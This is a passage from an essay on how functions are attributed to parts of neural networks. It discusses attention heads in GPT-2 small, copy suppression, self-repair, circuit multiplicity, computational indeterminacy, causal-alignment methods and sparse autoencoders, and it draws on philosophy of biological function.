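An induction head's function changes with the task. In a repeating text, it helps the model continue the pattern by copying the token it attends to. Here, its output mainly gives later heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads. Patching in the wrong position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in a different name at the same position lowered it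 by less than 8% as much. An induction head therefore has multiple functions in the ordinary sense, because it can help with both tasks and both descriptions are correct.

A head's measured contribution is always relative to a baseline, so the choice of inputs matters too, even with the task fixed. Wang and colleagues removed a head's contribution by replacing its output with an average over a set of sentences. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still have carried the information that some name was repeated, and a head that supplies this information would have seemed to do less. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which meant that each head's contribution was measured against sentences with no repeated name.

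Wang and colleagues also tested inputs outside the original set. In one test, they added a sentence about Mary's good day before the one in which John hands over the milk, so that both names were repeated. The model then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so the extra length alone does not explain the increase. When both names were repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the repeated "John". The "S" stands for "subject", because in the original sentences the only repeated name was always the subject of the last clause. That label may be too narrow, and "turns attention away from repeated names" may fit better. They did not analyse these sentences fully, so the broader label is still a hypothesis.

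### A head that lowers the right answer

The negative name movers look like a defect. One of them, head 10.7 in layer 10, attends to "Mary" and then makes "Mary" less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads might help the model hedge, since the loss is large when a model is confident and wrong.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined the same head, 10.7, on ordinary web text. When earlier parts of the model predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. They call this *copy suppression*. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

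They looked for this behaviour in the head's weights as well as in examples. For 84.70% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. They also gave the head a simplified input in which the model was predicting a single token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head matched most strongly with the predicted token.

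To estimate how much of the head's behaviour they had explained, they compared two ablations. One replaced the head's entire direct effect on the output with its average. The other removed everything *except* copy suppression. For each, they measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The share explained is

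$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression left}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{whole head removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

So when only copy suppression remains, the predictions move 23.1% as far as they do when the whole head is removed. This doesn't mean that the head suppresses copying 76.9% of the time. The 76.9% is also an average over web text, and for the 1% of predictions that removing the head affects most, copy suppression explains 88.1% of the effect.

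The labels "negative name mover" and "copy suppression" compete under only one reading of the older label. If "negative name mover" means only that the head lowers the correct name's score in these sentences, it describes an instance of copy suppression. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head lowers its score. McDougall and colleagues' description also explains why this happens. But if the older label means that the head's function is to suppress names, it competes with copy suppression and is wrong, because the head treats "love" in the same way. The head also lowers the scores of correct continuations in repeated sequences of random tokens, where there are no sentences or people to name.

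The choice between "suppresses names" and "suppresses copying" was only underdetermined, because the older data came from sentences about people and new inputs showed that the head also acts on other words. The question about the mouse's hearing also concerns how broadly to describe a function, but in that case several descriptions still fit the complete history.

The descriptions can also include the same mechanism but differ on whether it helps or harms the model. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small worse at choosing between Mary and John, but better at predicting web text as a whole. These evaluations don't conflict, because they concern different capacities. The name task alone therefore doesn't show that the model would be better off without the head.

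Head 10.7, which performs copy suppression, makes the model less overconfident, whereas most heads make it more overconfident, so one could also call it a calibration head. McDougall and colleagues warn that this effect may be incidental to why such heads form. The heads may instead form to correct the crude copying that a model learns early in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives this idea some support. It traced heads through the training of three models and found that writing the repeated name was already harmful before the heads that suppress it had developed. In those models, suppression helped because it lowered the score of the wrong name.

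Two components with the same label can play different roles if the systems around them differ. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a copy-suppressing head in a small network that sorts lists. That head can't read the output of the head that does most of the copying, so it can't be correcting that head's mistakes in the way proposed for GPT-2. It seems to play a supporting role instead, making small adjustments to the result. "This head suppresses copying" may be true in both networks, but it doesn't specify what the suppression does for each of them.

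### What a head does and what the model loses without it

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail the name task once they removed all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers called the eight with the most influence *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these eight closely resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and the other two favoured the subject.

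The name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, and the 5% loss shows only that other heads can replace them. An engineer who concluded from that loss alone that they do very little would be making the mistake that Cummins's example of the kidneys warns against. If a part had a function only when the body couldn't do without it, scientists who had discovered only the left kidney would have been wrong about its function because of a second kidney they had never seen.

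*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) quantifies the difference with the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right token. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The 0.5 is the head's direct contribution in the intact model, and the 0.2 is what the model loses without it. Reporting only one of these figures can easily mislead readers.

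Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads were a result of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for coping without them. If so, the heads are there, almost literally, in case the name movers fail. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout. Because nothing in that model's training removed parts at random, training can't have kept the compensating parts for their ability to compensate. On the selected-effect account, "backup" is therefore the wrong function for those parts, even though they do compensate when a researcher removes something.

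Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then changed the activation of these core neurons by degrees. Let λ be 1 when the core has its normal activation, −1 when it has the activation belonging to the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. For most of the later components they tested, the contribution $E$ to the right answer followed a straight line:

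$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose *b* is 1 and γ is −2. With the core intact, the component contributes −1, so it pushes against the right answer. At the halfway point it contributes +1, and when the core is fully reversed it contributes +3. The component responds to the core's activation in the same way throughout, but to a researcher who compares only the intact model with an ablated one, it seems to compensate for the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

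They fitted the lines using three values of λ and tested them on values in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those values, depending on the model. Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that these components, at least, are not idle spare parts.

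A downward-sloping line doesn't show that all the heads compensate in the same way. McDougall and colleagues found two kinds of compensation on the name task, and either could produce such a line. Negative heads have less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", which accounts for 39% of the repair. Backup heads attend more to "Mary" once the name movers are gone, which raises its score.

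A description of a component's function therefore has to specify the system that contains it. A counterweight opposes the right answer in the intact model but supports it in a model whose core neurons a researcher has reversed. If she writes just that the component "supports the right answer", her description fits only the altered model used in her experiment.

### Different circuits for the same job

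*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter to it, and naming the heads after the task. Since functions are relative to a task, different inputs might reveal different functions. But an analysis can also produce different circuits when the model is doing the same thing.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and it should continue with the target. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. An automated method removed each connection between components that made little difference to the output, leaving a circuit. They ran it three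 times per condition on each of five models from the open Pythia family, producing 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average only 36.6% of their combined connections, but two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model has one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones.

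Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other bands by adding the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core that all five conditions shared. Depending on the model, these connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Connections specific to rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. Exchanging activations between bands also hardly affected the results in the four larger models. The researchers call this *phantom specialisation*. A model often has several routes that would work, and small differences in the inputs can determine which one the method keeps.

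Their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the same method found two circuits that differed in what they did. The negative result is still limited, because the method treated each connection alike at every position in the text and didn't look at features within a component. Specialisation could exist at either of those finer levels. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, also varied the analysis settings on the name task and obtained differing circuits that were not interchangeable.

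Makou and colleagues also found that how well a circuit appears to work depends on how much of the rest of the model the researcher leaves running. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections even when the method selected only one. When Makou and colleagues did this with the shared core, its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, so most of its apparent success in the largest model came from connections outside the core.

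Other studies have found heads that do contribute to several tasks. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports "general-purpose" heads that help models handle different grammatical relations and language pairs. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) re-examined heads that earlier work had tied to particular relations between words. Searches on different relations selected different heads, but these heads shared a general tendency to follow the context, which carried over from one kind of relation to another. As with copy suppression, the earlier label described one use of a broader ability.

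A head's function may also depend on which other heads are active. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) scored heads for whether they helped or hindered a model on each task, and repeated the analysis with different random seeds. 84.0% of the heads clearly helped or hindered in at least one run, but only a small fraction did so in every run. The paper suggests that a head's function depends on the configuration of the other heads. If so, any correct description of the head would have to include the rest of the network. But the model was the same in every run, so some of the variation may come from the analysis arriving at different but equally good combinations of heads, much as it did in Makou and colleagues' circuits.

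## Assigning meanings to states, and counting the algorithms that fit

Researchers can agree on the task, the inputs and the containing system and still disagree about what a component computes. An activation or a voltage stands for "true" or "repeated name" only once someone adopts a *mapping*, the rule that assigns a system's physical states to the values of an algorithm's variables. Often several mappings fit equally well.

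Fresco, Copeland and Wolf adapt an example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*. A device has two inputs and one output, each carrying a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To describe the device in 0s and 1s, we have to group the middle voltage with either low or high.

| Inputs (in either order) | Output | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
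|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If middle counts as 0, the device computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If middle counts as 1, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The wiring and the voltages are the same in both cases.

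Suppose a fault makes the device output a high voltage when one input is high and the other is low. If middle counts as 0, this is an error, because AND should give 0 here and a high voltage means 1. If middle counts as 1, the output is correct, because OR should give 1. Both mappings describe the working device perfectly, but we have to choose between them to say whether the faulty one got the right answer.

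### Why the physics leaves the function open

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf start from a *grounding function*, which lists the physical output for each combination of physical inputs. A *labelling* replaces the physical quantities with symbols such as 0 and 1. If two labellings that use the same symbols give different mathematical functions, and nothing in the physical behaviour favours either, it is indeterminate which function the device computes. They treat the grounding function as a scientific hypothesis about the system, so we can't choose it freely. If we could, we could make any system compute anything.

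A device with only two voltage levels can raise the same question. If its output is high only when both inputs are high, it computes AND with high as 1, and OR with high as 0. Some functions escape because exchanging 0 and 1 throughout leaves them unchanged. NOT is an example, since it turns each value into the other whichever way round we name the voltages. But such functions are rare. There are $2^{2^n}$ Boolean functions of $n$ inputs (functions from 0s and 1s to a single 0 or 1), and the share that survive the exchange is

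$$\frac{2^{2^{n-1}}}{2^{2^n}} = 2^{-2^{n-1}}$$

That is a quarter of the possible functions for two inputs and one in 65,536 for five. These fractions give every function equal weight, though, and neither engineering nor evolution produces functions at random.

Gualtiero Piccinini objects that exchanging the names is an observer's act and doesn't change how the system works. That seems a fair reply to the two-level case, since renaming every voltage in a computer would leave the computer the same. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, therefore concentrate on the three-level device, where an observer must decide which physical differences matter as well as what to call them.

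Systems that vary smoothly can be indeterminate too. Locusts have a neuron that responds to approaching objects by combining signals about an object's apparent size and the speed of its image. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues asked whether the neuron adds these signals or multiplies them, and their recordings ruled out simple addition, so that question was only underdetermined. But the neuron seems to multiply by adding. Its input branches compress the signals, at least one of them logarithmically. The results add up where the branches meet, and the output end exponentiates the sum. Because $\log a + \log b = \log ab$, we can describe the meeting point as adding two logarithms or as multiplying the numbers they stand for. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue that further measurements at the meeting point won't favour either description.

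### Looking outside the device

They suggest looking at what comes before and after the part in question. In the locust, the compression upstream and the exponential downstream make use of multiplication, but with different neighbours the same meeting point might serve for addition. They acknowledge that the neighbouring parts may be equally open to redescription. Researchers may then only be able to say that the meeting point multiplies *given* that its neighbours compute logarithms and exponentials.

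Piccinini considers nothing beyond the sensors and muscles at the system's edge. He adds that a system usually performs its "maximal task", the one that uses all of its distinct inputs and outputs. The device would then compute a three-valued function instead of AND or OR. This is a sensible default if whatever receives the output responds differently to each of the three voltages. But Fresco, Artiga and Wolf point out that real devices don't always perform their maximal task. For example, the arithmetic unit of a computer processor typically has inputs that it doesn't use in many contexts.

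Shagrir appeals to what the voltages represent. Suppose the device controls a robot arm, and its middle output raises the arm to between 45 and 90 degrees. If that output means "movement", the device computes OR, and if it means "no movement", it computes AND. Watching the arm doesn't tell us which it computes, because the arm rises to the same height either way. We would need a theory of what gives the voltage its meaning. Teleosemantics is one such theory, but it relies on functions, so Enç's objection applies again.

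Fresco, Artiga and Wolf use biological function without appealing to meaning. They imagine plankton with two light sensors. The animal swims upwards if both sensors detect bright light, drifts if neither detects any, and otherwise moves sideways. If this system evolved to find food near the surface, only upward movement matters, and the system computes AND. If it evolved to get away from competitors, any movement helps, and it computes OR. They propose to look inside the system first and to consider these more distant effects only if its internal workings don't settle what it computes.

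This works when the distant function is clear, but it may not be. They allow that one system might evolve to serve both purposes, and would then compute different functions in different contexts. The problem with the frog's detector also applies to the distant function, since swimming upwards might be for reaching bright water, food or uncontaminated food.

Garson argues that a trait's proper function is always its most proximal effect, so the heart's function is to beat and not to deliver oxygen. That rule would remove the doubt about distant functions. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf reply that biologists routinely attribute functions at several distances, and that we better explain why the pancreas exists by mentioning the control of blood sugar as well as the release of insulin. In any case, the rule doesn't determine whether the device computes AND or OR. The device's most proximal effect is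 to produce a certain voltage for each pair of input voltages, and both mappings start from those voltages.

### Every explanation of a very small network

The voltage device is an invented example, and trained networks might not fit as many descriptions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough to search exhaustively. They define an explanation as a circuit and a mapping. A *circuit* is any part of the network's graph of neurons and connections that contains at least one path from an input to an output. A *mapping* assigns the activations of a neuron, or a group of neurons, to the values of each variable in an algorithm, and every value must have some activations assigned to it.

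The mapping must also be *consistent*. If $h$ is the activation of some neurons, $N$ the network's next step, $A$ the algorithm's next step, and $\tau$ and $\tau'$ the mappings before and after that step, then

$$\tau'(N(h)) = A(\tau(h))$$

In other words, running the network and then translating gives the same value as translating and then running the algorithm. Two explanations are *incompatible* if they explain the same behaviour and simplify in the same way, but use different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This condition excludes the harmless case in which one description is only more detailed than another.

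The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons, and one output. Méloux and colleagues trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and searched it in two ways.

In one search, they started with circuits. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed every logic gate that each neuron's activations could consistently represent. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

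For the other search, they started with just two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, and tried to place the intermediate gates on every possible set of neurons. A placement counted as perfect if changing the gate's value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching neurons in the network. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect minimal mappings, meaning that the count excludes any mapping that another one includes.

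Another XOR network, whose interpretations the paper lists neuron by neuron, helps explain these numbers. From the gates and boundaries given for one circuit, we can infer that a neuron in the first hidden layer has a low activation when both inputs are 1, a middle one when exactly one is, and a high one when neither is. As with the voltage device, the neuron's function depends on where we put the boundary between 0 and 1. If we put it at −0.003, the middle activation counts as 1 and the neuron computes "not both", but if we put it at 0.321, the middle activation counts as 0 and the neuron computes "neither".

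We have the same choice for another neuron in the same layer. We can't consistently label both neurons "not both", because later steps could then not distinguish one active input from none. But we can call either neuron "not both" and the other "neither". Including the choices at later neurons, this circuit has 24 interpretations, and the whole network has 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations.

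The many interpretations of a single circuit are better evidence of indeterminacy than the 85 circuits are, because the neurons and their activations stay the same and only the mapping changes. The 85 circuits show that many parts of the network could each do the job alone, but in the intact network the removed parts were also contributing, so the count doesn't show that rival accounts of the intact network are equally good.

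Some of the rival algorithms also differ very little. Méloux and colleagues didn't count a swap of the names 0 and 1 as a new interpretation in the search that began with circuits. But in the search that began with algorithms, four of 56 possible formulas fitted the further XOR network, and two of the four were

$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big)$$

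where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The intermediate gates of these formulas can occupy the same neurons and differ only in which state we call 1, so Piccinini would presumably treat them as one algorithm. The location would still be open, though, because either of two neurons can supply $A \lor B$.

### Larger networks, more tasks and simpler explanations

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers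 considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons in each hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates the network had to compute at once rose from one to four, then did not change significantly from four to six. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more to do should use its activations more efficiently. This gives some reason for optimism about language models, which perform many tasks, but the effect of size works in the other direction.

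Adding random noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6. But each remaining circuit had more interpretations, so the average total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only its last few layers, which had three, three, three and one neurons. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behavior on the training images. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits. This network is still fairly small, and only tests on pretrained language models can show how far the problem extends to them.

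Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity (the share of components a circuit leaves out) singles out one explanation in their experiments. The circuit with 24 interpretations is an example. A preference for small circuits can't choose among the 24, because they all belong to the same circuit. Counting gates can also leave a tie. In one short interpretation, one first-layer neuron computes "not both", the other computes "neither", and the output is 1 if the former is true and the latter false. Exchanging the roles of the two first-layer neurons gives another interpretation with exactly the same gates.

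Even when one explanation is the simplest, it may be only slightly simpler than the others. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node. A researcher who wants a short description can reasonably dismiss it, but she would need another reason to think that networks themselves use the fewest possible gates.

Perhaps an explanation of a network doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions in different terms, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might likewise be judged by how well they help us predict and control. This standard is enough for someone who wants to change the network's output, but not for someone who wants to know whether a particular neuron's output is wrong, since "not both"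 and "neither" require different outputs when only one input is 1.

### Exchanging states between inputs

Méloux and colleagues tested algorithms for *causal alignment*, the match between an algorithm and a network when we change corresponding states of both. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains causal alignment with a task about sameness. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two answers.

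Suppose the input is two squares and two smiling faces. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". We now take the value for the first pair from a different input, in which the first pair is a square and a circle. In the algorithm, "match" becomes "no match" and the answer changes to "no". In the network, we patch the activations that supposedly carry this value, and check whether its answer changes to "no" as well. If $b$ is the original input, $s$ the source of the replacement and $X$ the set of inputs, then *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of all pairs for which the outputs agree:

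$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network}(b \leftarrow s) = \text{algorithm}(b \leftarrow s)\,\big]$$

This is a stricter test than comparing ordinary outputs, because an algorithm that gives all the right answers but computes them differently from the network can still fail it. But it also requires a mapping, and the variable may not correspond to a distinct group of neurons. In earlier work on the sameness task, Geiger and others found no set of whole neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they did find a match after rotating the activation space so that each new coordinate was a mixture of neurons. A common method, *distributed alignment search*, uses gradient descent to find such a rotation.

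*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several mappings may pass. Agreement under intervention also doesn't by itself show where a variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that to locate it, we must also assign it a group of the network's own variables.

### What an unrestricted mapping allows

A rotation is a simple mapping, and nothing in the definition of causal alignment requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any reversible mapping, however complicated. They made five assumptions:

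1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, they proved that *any* algorithm for the task aligns perfectly with the network. The proof covers the interventions researchers normally use, which use values produced by actual inputs.

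If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input, and a complicated enough mapping can calculate the algorithm's variable from it, even if the network never does. When we then exchange that variable between two inputs, the mapping has to translate the result back into an activation. If some activation exists for every output, the mapping can translate the result into one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the mapping performs the computation that we attribute to the network.

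The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the assumption about different activations almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding. They acknowledge that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. For the name task, they tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order "Mary, John, Mary" or "Mary, John, John". With a flexible non-linear mapping, the algorithm aligned perfectly with Pythia language models whose weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping gave near-perfect alignment throughout training.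 On the sameness task, the most complex mapping reached over 80% alignment on an untrained network.

Such a score can't be evidence that an untrained model has a component for tracking the order of names. But the mappings didn't always succeed. On the sameness task, an algorithm that copies the first object and does all the comparing later scored around 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a mapping that wasn't powerful enough, so the theorem describes what is possible in principle, which a given search may not find.

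### Restricting the mapping

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, but this restriction is hard to justify. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear mapping's score did rise during training roughly as the model learned the task, as we would hope. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear mapping captures, so a linear test could miss a variable that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow, given that a simple one may miss real structure and a complex one may produce structure that the network doesn't have.

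Testing a mapping on new inputs helps somewhat. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping for the name task on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had learned particular names rather than a general record of their order.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this. They accept that under an unrestricted mapping the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since we can use the mapping to control the network's output. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. If a child solves the sameness task with shapes and faces, and we say she compares the pairs by checking each for a match, we should expect her to succeed with arrows too. A mapping fitted to particular inputs gives us no reason to expect the network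 to succeed on others.

They expect the right restriction on mappings to vary with the system and the task, and they don't conclude that mappings must always be linear. This seems right, but it means the choice of mapping depends partly on what we want to predict.

They also raise a problem about errors. Suppose a network nearly always follows the sameness algorithm but treats one mismatched pair as a match. We would like to say that it has misrepresented that pair. But we could write a second algorithm that differs only in counting this pair as a match. That algorithm fits the network perfectly, and by its standard the network has made no mistake. To call the response an error, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well, perhaps because it is simpler or because a larger system corrects the network when the network departs from that algorithm. The example of the frog and the pellet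 raised a similar difficulty.

### Dormant pathways

Even a linear mapping can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction in activation space can activate a *dormant* pathway, one the model wasn't using, and so change the output as if the patch had changed a feature's value.

Two numbers are enough to see how this works. Let an activation be $(d, s)$. The number $d$ is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, but later layers ignore it. The number $s$ affects the output, but on ordinary inputs it is always 0. Patching $d$ alone changes nothing that later layers use, and patching $s$ alone replaces 0 with 0. Now patch the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, taking its value from an input at $(1,0)$ and inserting it into one at $(-1,0)$:

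$$(-1,0) + \big[(2,0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

Now $s$ is 1 and the output changes. Nothing connects the feature to the output in the unpatched network, even though the diagonal seems to carry it there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that an intervention can be faithful even if it involves a direction that later layers ignore, because a real feature may lie partly along such a direction. In the two-number example, if ordinary inputs moved the activation from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, patching the diagonal would reproduce a change the network makes by itself, even though later layers use only half of it. They also argued, as Méloux and colleagues report, that explanations found this way still help us predict and manipulate the model.

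Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once everyone states what the explanation is for. That is true when the purpose is prediction or control, but a researcher who attributes a causal-role function to the pathway needs to know whether it was active *before* she intervened. Makelov and colleagues ask for further evidence that the model uses the patched direction, though they don't reject patching directions.

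In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) extended the worry to active pathways. A model may have one direction that separates two kinds of input and another that controls the output, with no normal connection between them. They proved that, if the inputs are well enough separated, a reversible linear mapping can join the two directions and pass the alignment test. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In one experiment, they trained a mapping that used the gender of a sentence's subject to control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

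The researchers' other main example is a more plausible explanation than that rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do the same. The researchers looked for a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. They couldn't align the variable with the model using a rotation alone. When they followed the rotation with a linear map on just two dimensions, exchanging the "carry" value changed answers as the algorithm predicts, for example from 91 to 81.

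They then ablated those two dimensions. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random pairs. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model never used the two dimensions, but the positions of ordinary inputs also suggest that it didn't. In a genuine case, where the subject's number does control the verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where an intervention would produce singular and plural verbs. In the carry example, sums with and without a carry lay apart, but both were in a region where intervening left the answer unchanged.

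## Choosing the component and wording its label

Anyone who attributes a function to part of a network must first choose the part, and then choose words for what it does. An anatomist can point to a heart before deciding what it does, but the parts of a network are less obvious. Researchers noticed the two "carry" dimensions in Llama, for example, only through a search, and a different search might have found others.

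### From neurons to features

Many neurons are active for several unrelated things, which complicates choosing the neuron as the component, even though networks are built out of neurons. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A space of *n* dimensions fits only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but when *n* is large it fits vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Each neuron is one axis of this space, and many feature directions point slightly along it, so the neuron responds to all of those features. If only a few features occur at once, later layers can still mostly separate them.

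To find such directions, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that re-expresses the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The rule σ sets negative values to zero, and in "TopK" versions it keeps only the *k* largest. Every feature therefore has two directions. A row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when the feature is active, and a column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is what it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

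$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises having many features active at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions add the third term to bring features that are never active back into use.

This objective doesn't depend on how the network uses its activations. Suppose a network uses one direction for "blue" and a perpendicular one for "square", so that a blue square produces the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder can reconstruct this activation perfectly from two features of strength 1, or from a single "blue square" feature of strength √2 along the diagonal. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, it is 2 for the two features and about 1.41 for the single one. An autoencoder with spare features therefore tends to learn "blue square", even though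 the network itself represents colour and shape separately.

### Two tests of whether the features are the network's own

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for this effect in real models. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They mainly studied eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

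To test whether a smaller autoencoder's features were complete, researchers inserted features from a larger one into it. If the reconstruction improved, the inserted feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and the new feature duplicated it. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones, predicted the outcome fairly well. Features whose best match in the smaller autoencoder scored below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. The autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 without a close match in the one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

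To test whether features divide further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of one with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It split the direction for "Albert Einstein" into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55.47% of the variance in the directions, so the "Albert Einstein" feature may be more than a combination of its parts.

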